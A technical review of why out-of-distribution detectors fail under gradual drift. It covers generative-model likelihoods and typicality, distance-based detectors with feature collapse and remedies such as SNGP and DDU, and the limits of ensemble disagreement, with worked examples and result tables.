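Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. With H as the average of −log p(x) over the training data, the score becomes

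S(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

One test averages −log p(x) over a small batch of images and compares the result with the model's entropy. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of batches of familiar images. The test failed when familiar and unfamiliar images had nearly the same distribution of likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, and a Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces.

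Kirichenko and colleagues object that inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all familiar or all novel. Drift is a partial exception. An ageing camera changes every image in a batch, so averaging over the batch would help detect the change, but a new object that appears in one image out of a hundred would barely change the average.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the model were exactly right. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A reading of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a reading of 0.3 has density 0.6, so 0.3 looks more novel. Now let the sensor store x³ instead, which loses no information. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which x³ changes:

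2x / 3x² = 2 / 3x

The first reading now has density 0.74 and the second 2.22, so their order has reversed. If the sensor stored x², both densities would be exactly 1, and neither a density score nor a typicality test could distinguish the readings. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a very general class of distributions, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density constant in this way. A density score therefore depends on the data format, which nobody chose with novelty detection in mind.

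### Wrong model or wrong question

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to the models instead. They assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples. If so, a house number has zero true density in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect it. They concede that nobody can test this assumption.

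Their example shows how small the error could be. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 novel ones that should have probability zero. A model that wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the novel images, spread evenly, gives each of them 0.000001 and each familiar image 0.00000099. It now ranks every novel image above every familiar one, yet its average log-likelihood on familiar data has fallen only from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 novel images, moving 0.01% is enough. Such a model would still generate convincing pictures, because it would almost never generate a novel image.

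Lily Zhang and colleagues also prove that no single-input test works against every kind of novelty. For example, if familiar data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, moving every sample onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre produces a different distribution. Each sample keeps the same density under the Gaussian, so a density score does no better than chance at telling the two distributions apart.

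Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) disagree about the cause. They built a different outlier test on the typical-set idea and take its success as a sign that the failure of likelihood tests need not mean the underlying model is faulty. The question is still open, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the typical-set explanation as the standard one. The cause matters for a detector in long service because better training could eventually remove a model error but could not remove a dependence on coordinates.

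### A better fit that detects worse

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors, including density models, measure something other than novelty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and a density model provides only the denominator.

Their example has one dimension. Familiar data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data follow N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), and engineers can choose μ. The novelty score then rises with the distance between x and μ, which gives these values:

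| Model's centre μ | Average log-likelihood lost on familiar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (exact fit) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| towards −∞ | unlimited | 0.921 |

The exact fit flags inputs on both sides of zero, so half of its false alarms fall on the side where novel inputs rarely appear. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it misses 48% of novel inputs, while a model centred far to the left, which flags only high values, misses 36%.

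The far-left model beats the exact fit only because somebody knew where the novel data would appear, so a bad fit is not a good policy. If the novel data had followed N(−2, 1) instead, the far-left model's AUROC would have been 0.079, while the exact fit's would have stayed at 0.855.

Li and colleagues found similar conflicts between fit and detection in larger models. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance, which describes how features vary together, with a trivial one. At every step, the model fit familiar data less well but detected new classes better. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on faces, the worst-fitting models also detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

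They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from images, using its training loss as the novelty score. This score detected iNaturalist wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed badly on close-up textures. Although the generator had learned only from ImageNet, it could often restore noisy textures accurately, so their loss stayed low. Like the flows, it had apparently learned something general about pictures.

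### Repairs

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) compares the model with a second, "background" model:

S(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the background model trains on noisy copies of the data, which lose most of the content but keep the general statistics. If both models assign the same likelihood to an image's background, the background terms cancel and only the content affects the score. Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with a file compressor and subtract the compressed size from −log₂ p(x), both in bits per dimension.

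For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the compressor raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped much less with CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as the familiar ones (0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++). It can also shift the error elsewhere, as *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) found with a VAE trained on clothing:

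| Novel images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Each repair fixed detection of the digits but reduced detection of some other easy case to roughly chance. This trade-off is avoidable, since the paper's own method had an AUROC of at least 0.887 on all eight novel sets it was tested on.

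Recent work mostly keeps the generative model and changes the novelty score. *LACToS* (2026), which looks for anomalies in parts of an image, reports that typicality has proved more effective than likelihood for whole images, especially in high dimensions. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* describes a typicality signal for diffusion models based on the ratio between the slope and curvature of the log-density. This ratio is close to 1 on the Gaussian shell. On real data, it stays fairly constant for familiar inputs and changes for novel ones.

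*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that familiar and novel inputs separate more robustly at the noisiest stage of the diffusion process. But *EigenScore* (2025) found that diffusion likelihoods and several related scores overlapped heavily between familiar and novel images in a comparison involving CIFAR-100, and therefore proposed measuring how uncertain the model is when it removes noise. Li and colleagues doubt that typicality can solve the problem, because it also depends on what one measures. For example, the centre of the Gaussian is highly atypical in its distance from the origin, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is typical.

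### Drift that makes the detector quieter

A plain likelihood detector would raise fewer alarms each year if its inputs became simpler, smoother or lower in contrast. A lens that slowly hazes over would change inputs in this way, as would software updates that remove more noise. Two experiments support the direction of this effect. Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs and house-number images towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both rose. Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, up to a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. Both experiments altered images artificially rather than following real inputs over years.

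The 3,072-dimensional Gaussian illustrates the possible effect. Suppose the threshold initially gives a 5% false-alarm rate, novel images have 10% more variance than familiar ones, and every image loses 1% of its contrast a year.

| Years in service | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 30% |
| 3 | below 0.01% | 60% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 97% |

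The AUROC stays above 0.99 throughout, because fading shrinks every score by the same factor. An operator would notice only that false alarms had stopped, which could easily look like an improvement. A real detector would probably lose its calibration more slowly, because the likelihoods of real images spread much more widely than those of a Gaussian with independent pixels.

In this example, by contrast, a typicality test with limits set for 5% false alarms at the start would flag about 98% of familiar images after five years. It would also accept about 95% of the novel ones, because fading would have reduced their higher variance to the level that familiar images had at the start. If the inputs became busier instead, for instance because new cameras recorded finer detail, both detectors would raise more false alarms.

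## Distance-based detectors and feature collapse

Distance detectors compare inputs by the classifier's internal features instead of their pixels, so they can respond only to changes that alter those features. The features may retain very little information that doesn't help separate the classifier's classes.

### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis detector, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced for neural classifiers, allows for features that vary more in some directions than in others. In its basic form it has three steps:

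1. Run the training images through the network and record each one's features f(x), usually from the layer before the logits.
2. Compute the mean μ_c of the features in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes.
3. Measure the distance from a new input to every class mean and keep the smallest:

S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input at (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, while an input at (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. Both inputs are two units from the mean, but a value of 2 is far outside the usual range of the second feature.

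The 2018 method also nudges each input towards its nearest class, scores it at every layer and combines the scores with learned weights. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the 2018 method needed these additions, and tuning on examples of novel data, to achieve competitive results.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. The detector divides every feature vector by its length, measures the straight-line distance from the new vector to each stored training vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. Dividing a vector by its length discards its magnitude, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Drift that multiplied all the features by the same factor would therefore leave the score unchanged.

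### What a classifier has no reason to keep

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term feature collapse for when a network maps novel inputs to the same features as familiar ones. It explains the cause with a small example. Each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x1, with occasional noise. The best possible classifier uses only x1, so the network can discard x2 without losing accuracy. If it does, it maps the input (1, 1000) to the same features as (1, 0), even though an x2 of 1000 is far outside the training data.

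Suppose a Mahalanobis detector uses features from an encoder that keeps x1 and discards x2. Ignoring the label noise, the two classes have feature means of about 0.8 and −0.8. A threshold set for 5% false alarms then flags inputs with x1 above 1.96 or below −1.96. The inputs (1, 1000) and (1, 0) both score 0.11.

Suppose the average of x2 rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each year while the distribution of x1 stays the same. The table compares this detector with one that measures distance from the training mean using both x1 and x2.

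| Years in service | Average of x2 | Flagged, using the encoder | Flagged, using both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 20 | 2 | 5% | 42% |
| 30 | 3 | 5% | 77% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | over 99% |

The encoder's column would still show 5% after a thousand years. No other score computed from the same feature, including a nearest-neighbour score, would change either, because the encoder has already discarded the information needed to detect the shift.

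Whether this is a fault depends on what x2 stands for. Van Amersfoort and colleagues contrast an abnormal value in a medical record, which a doctor would want to know about, with the surface temperature of a distant planet, which the model should ignore. If x2 is irrelevant, the drift is harmless covariate shift and the detector that uses both numbers is raising false alarms. If large values of x2 eventually change the correct label, the detector on the encoder gives no warning. We can't tell from the training data which case applies, because they contain no large values of x2.

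The same thing happens with photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs, which were not in its training data, almost entirely overlapped its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance.

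Real networks usually keep more information than the encoder in the example does. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the Mahalanobis detector works well because it uses information that is not useful for classification. Some of that information must therefore survive training, but ordinary training doesn't control how much survives or in which directions.

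### Forcing the network to preserve distances

Most remedies aim at a two-sided condition on the encoder, known as a bi-Lipschitz condition. For any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound keeps the features from jumping when the input changes slightly. The lower bound rules out collapse, because inputs that differ must have features that differ. The encoder in the example violates the lower bound, since (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart as inputs and 0 apart as features.

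DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one centroid e_c per class. It scores each class by

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centroid and σ sets how fast the score falls with distance. The class with the highest K_c is the prediction, and if even the highest is low, the input counts as novel. To discourage collapse, training adds a gradient penalty:

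λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

A two-sided penalty applies when the network's output changes too fast or too slowly with the input. Penalising only fast change would not be enough, because a constant function would avoid the penalty.

The penalty doesn't guarantee the lower bound, because it controls the length of the gradient but has no effect on directions at right angles to it. A function equal to x1 has a gradient of (1, 0), whose length is 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores x2. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap, call their explanation speculative and rely on the results. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered classification accuracy by one percentage point.

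DUQ has also been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a ResNet-50 until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

Spectral normalisation comes with a proof that it limits how much a residual block can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses it in the method SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). Each block of a residual network adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If two inputs are a distance D apart and their corrections differ by at most αD, with α below 1, the corrections can't cancel the difference between the inputs, so the block's outputs stay between (1 − α)D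 and (1 + α)D apart. Spectral normalisation keeps α small by capping the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten blocks with α = 0.5 give a lower bound of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and an upper bound of about 58. The network can't discard x2, but it may shrink it a thousandfold relative to the input. In practice the cap is often looser than the proof requires. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts the code of Mukhoti and colleagues, sets it to 3, and a cap above 1 no longer ensures any lower bound at all. (Jeremiah Liu and colleagues made the cap adjustable because other common training techniques also rescale the layers.)

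SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process, which predicts a variance along with each value. The variance is low near the training data and rises with distance. With a single noise-free training point and the kernel that SNGP approximates, the variance is 0 at the point, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2, then levels off at 1. SNGP combines the Gaussian process with spectral normalisation, and on CIFAR-10 it detected novelty better than either did alone.

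Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features. The novelty score is the negative log-density under the weighted sum of these Gaussians. On the benchmarks they used, DDU outperformed DUQ and SNGP and roughly matched an ensemble of five networks.

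DDU also separates ambiguity from novelty, which DUQ does not. In DUQ, an ambiguous digit, halfway between a 3 and an 8, lies far from both centroids and so looks novel. DDU uses the softmax output to measure that ambiguity. Its protection against feature collapse is still only what spectral normalisation provides. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained two older networks without residual connections, LeNet and VGG-16, on handwritten digits, the feature densities of clothing pictures overlapped those of the digits.

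Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz bound would preserve pixel distances between images, which can be a poor measure of novelty. In a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image by 5.5 units, while adding an object that covers 5 × 5 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 moves it by only 4.3. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues argue that the upper and lower bounds together usually lead the network to preserve meaningful distances, but the evidence on stronger regularisation gives some reason to doubt this.

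### When the sun goes down in a simulator

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested these methods under gradually changing conditions. They use "calibration" to mean how well higher uncertainty scores distinguish the model's wrong answers from its right ones, not to describe a detector's false-alarm rate. They measure it by AUROC.

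For image classification, they trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. For driving scenes, where the model labels every pixel, they corrupted Cityscapes street photographs in the same way. They also built a smoother shift in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained on scenes with the sun directly overhead and tested on scenes where the sun sank step by step to five degrees below the horizon and the rain increased in four steps.

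The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and MIR, which makes the network reconstruct its input from its features. The simple baseline was softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
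| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100 or the driving scenes. DDU's 0.467 on CARLA means its score was slightly higher for correctly labelled pixels than for wrongly labelled ones. Postels and colleagues conclude that these methods are considerably worse calibrated under shift than scalable Bayesian methods, and that only SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy. Their CARLA results support this less clearly than their other results do, because SNGP only ties with softmax entropy there and Monte Carlo dropout falls slightly below both.

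They also varied the strength of the regularisation on networks trained on handwritten digits, then rotated the digits by up to 180 degrees. If preserving distances improved calibration, stronger regularisation should have improved it too. The rank correlation between strength and calibration was 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. It was high only for MIR (0.96), which doesn't rely on a distance between inputs. In the two-number example, MIR's reconstruction task would force the encoder to keep x2, because x2 can't be reconstructed from x1.

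DDU's feature density was designed to find unfamiliar inputs, not wrong answers, and Postels and colleagues found that the same methods remained competitive at detecting novel data. But an operator facing slow drift needs to know when the model has started to fail, and as a street darkens at dusk, the features of its images can shift a long way before the model starts to mislabel them.

### Replies that drop the distance constraint

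Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, respond to these results with the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB). DAB represents each input as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point, and learns a codebook of typical distributions that summarises the training set. The novelty score is the input's expected distance from the codebook, measured by how much the input's distribution differs from those in the codebook.

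On clean CIFAR-10 images, DAB separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.930, against 0.897 for SNGP and 0.951 for an ensemble of five. On ImageNet, it slightly beat the ensemble (0.868 against 0.861) and detected the novel images in ImageNet-O clearly better (0.743 against 0.642). These comparisons use unshifted familiar images, so they don't test for the problem that Postels and colleagues found under gradual change.

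DAB also works on a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, which makes it practical for systems already in service, but then it can't recover anything the network has discarded. Even full training gives no obvious protection in the two-number example, because the objective rewards features that predict the label and stay close to the codebook. Keeping x2 would not improve the prediction and would spread the inputs further from the codebook.

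Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that Lipschitz constraints can cause collapse, citing a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small Lipschitz constant concentrate around their mean. However, a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the distance between two inputs' features relative to the distance between the inputs, and collapse depends on the lower bound. Multiplying every feature by 0.1 makes the constant ten times smaller, but inputs are no harder to tell apart if the detector rescales its threshold. The paper's method compares features with learned prototypes, and the proof that it preserves distances also establishes only an upper bound, which a constant function would satisfy.

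In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) observed that training increases the length of the feature vector for every image, easy or hard, so they split the length into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.067, compared with 0.090 for SNGP and 0.183 for DUQ. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* measures feature densities in earlier layers of the network, where the classifier may have discarded less information.

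None of these has displaced the older methods. The software library *probly* (2026) includes both DUQ and DDU, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still rates SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. The survey also says that SNGP can't represent the kind of disagreement that ensembles measure.

### How much of the error lies in the features

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of a distance detector's error comes from information missing from the features and how much from a poor choice of distance. Using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, they fitted a linear classifier, their "oracle", to labelled features from both familiar and novel images. No real detector has such labels. They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible, because the features do not separate the two groups. That is slightly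 too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses.

Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder novel sets from the familiar images. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector did worse, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions of variation that worked best for a given novel set, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

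The useful directions differed between kinds of novelty. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with the new classes of *ImageNet-OOD* made the detector worse at recognising textures and wildlife photographs. Tuning a distance to one decade's novelties could therefore make it less sensitive to the next decade's, although Li and colleagues compared separate image sets rather than following one shift over time.

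The amount of missing information falls only slowly as models get larger. Across twelve models of increasing size and broader pretraining, the best of six detection scores always fell short of the oracle on *ImageNet-OOD*. For the largest model, a DINOv2 transformer, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95. Irrelevant features again caused much of the remaining gap between the detectors and the oracle, and more pretraining had not stopped those features from affecting the detection scores.

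## Ensembles whose members agree on the wrong answer

A distance detector relies on one network's features, so it can't use information that network has discarded. An ensemble might avoid this problem. Its networks usually share their training data and architecture but start from different random weights. Training makes them tend to agree on familiar inputs but doesn't constrain them to agree elsewhere, so disagreement can indicate novelty. But the detector will miss a novel input if all the networks give the same wrong answer to it.

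### Doubt within networks and disagreement between them

The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log K when K classes are equally likely. If p_m is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average over M members, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The first part is the members' average entropy, which is high when each member is unsure. The second, I, measures how much they disagree. It is called mutual information because it equals the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing which member made the prediction. Many papers call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

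Here are two ensembles of three networks, with natural logarithms:

| Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) from all three | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

If the image shows a bicycle, the first ensemble would probably flag it, but the second would accept it because its answers look like those for an ordinary cat. If all three members instead gave each class a probability of one third, the total entropy would again be 1.10 but the disagreement would be 0. Unlike softmax confidence, disagreement can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which the networks have learned different things.

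When all members agree on the wrong answer for a novel input, their disagreement is too low to set off an alarm, and adding members does not fix this. This is a more serious problem than the upper limit on disagreement, which is log M for M members, or 1.61 for five members even with 1,000 classes. *Position* (2026) argues that this limit helps explain why disagreement separates familiar and novel inputs poorly, but an input near the limit would set off an alarm anyway.

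### What ensembles gained in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts, online adverts and bacterial DNA. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, producing 80 altered test sets for each. One of the other methods was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out familiar data.

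The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the altered sets. (This is the classifier's calibration, not a detector's false-alarm rate.)

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
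| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but less well for larger ones, because its constant suited only the old conditions. Ensembles held up best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But on the advert data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of category values with random ones, the ensemble did worse than a single network, with an upper quartile of 0.141 against 0.135.

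Every method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. In the DNA test, which mixed 10 known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, even the best method got fewer than 65% of its answers right when its confidence was at least 90%.

These results concern the averaged prediction, so they don't establish that disagreement helped. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested that in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* with 13 ensembles of five networks each. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but the difference almost vanished when they compared images on which the individual members were equally unsure. Disagreement had risen because each network had become less sure, and it added little further information about the shift.

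Abe and colleagues also argue that a single larger network gives the same benefits as an ensemble of similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's filters did not help under medium or strong shift, but their wider networks were no more accurate under those shifts, so the two results are compatible.

The shifted images in this test all belonged to known classes. Ensembles have done better on new classes and populations. In the ImageNet tests reported with *probly*, an ensemble clearly outperformed a single network at detecting novelty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and found mutual information the most reliable at separating familiar from novel inputs. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), disagreement among five networks trained on intensive-care records detected newborns'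 records as novel with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for softmax confidence.

Unanimity on novel inputs is clearly not the general rule for ensembles. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that average disagreement in an ordinary ensemble was 3.2 times as high on novel inputs as on familiar ones. Such ratios can make a detector look better than it is. In the hospital test, a variance-based score had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC, because its values for novel and familiar inputs overlapped more.

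### How averaging hides disagreement

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes one way disagreement can disappear. Kirsch trained 24 Wide-ResNets (a type of convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and split them into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. He averaged the predictions within each group and used the disagreement between groups as the novelty score. As the groups grew, disagreement on house numbers from SVHN shrank towards zero, which Kirsch calls epistemic uncertainty collapse, and the AUROC slowly fell.

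The mechanism follows from an identity:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

The total disagreement stays the same because the 24 networks are the same. Suppose two of four networks predict (0.9, 0.1) for two classes and the other two predict (0.1, 0.9). Their disagreement is 0.37. If the four are split into two groups with one network of each kind, both groups predict (0.5, 0.5) and the disagreement between them is 0. All of the 0.37 is then within the groups, and the score doesn't include disagreement within groups. Random differences average out in the same way in larger groups.

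The fall in AUROC is harder to interpret. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so it would not change if averaging shrank every input's score by the same factor. But Kirsch's design also reduced the number of groups, and two groups give only one comparison, which makes the score noisier. Some of the lost AUROC may come from this noise. Having fewer groups does not explain the shrinkage, because disagreement also fell in a small regression task where Kirsch kept ten groups and enlarged each from 1 to 64 networks. It fell even far from the training data.

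Kirsch suggests that a wide network may already act like an ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a related result for a simpler model that fits a linear output to random features. When there are more features than the data require, an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The theorem is about the ensemble's average prediction, so it doesn't establish that wide deep networks stop disagreeing.

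In Kirsch's test on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but separated novel inputs from familiar ones slightly better. Making the networks 128 times as wide cut average disagreement on clothing pictures from 0.228 to 0.110. Disagreement on familiar digits fell proportionally more, from 0.040 to 0.010, and the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.848. An operator who switched to the wider networks would miss more novel inputs if they kept the old threshold, but would do slightly better than before if they reset it on familiar data. However, Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found a marked loss of detection with similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

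### Graph networks that learn nearly the same function

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found much stronger agreement among ensemble members in networks that process graphs, such as road maps or molecules. In these networks, each node repeatedly combines its own information with its neighbours'. On image benchmarks, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. The gain was below 1% on the graph classification tasks and usually about 5% on the regression tasks.

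The members computed nearly the same function with different weights. The weights must have differed, because averaging them into one network generally gave worse results than a typical member did.

Vieira and colleagues then trained on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and tested on nodes in tightly linked neighbourhoods. On the regression dataset, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. Its uncertainty estimates therefore reflected the larger errors hardly better than a single network's did.

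They trace the agreement to smoothing. All members match the labels at the training nodes, so they agree there. If their predictions also change little from one node to the next, they can't move far apart in between. When the members fit the labels exactly, the total variance V between their predictions satisfies

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is the upper limit on the average roughness of the predictions (the sum of squared differences between linked nodes), E_min is the lowest roughness possible for predictions that fit the labels, and λ measures how well the unlabelled nodes connect to labelled ones. For one unlabelled node between two labelled ones, λ is 2. For a chain of nine unlabelled nodes between two labelled ones, λ is 0.098, so the limit on V is about 20 times as high. Members can therefore disagree more about a new road far from any sensor than about new behaviour on a well-monitored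 one.

The bound depends on a graph, so it does not apply to image classifiers. It also does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates from graph networks. On a traffic-speed benchmark where the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were worse than a constant guess, a Bayesian version of the network did slightly better than that guess.

### Does disagreement vanish as familiar data accumulate?

A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single setting. An ensemble is often described as a rough sample from the posterior. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that the posterior contracts as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the model would be certain of its weights, and its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including novel ones. They illustrate this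 with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that has a Bayesian output layer on a fixed ResNet-18. As they added training data, its novelty detection worsened and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

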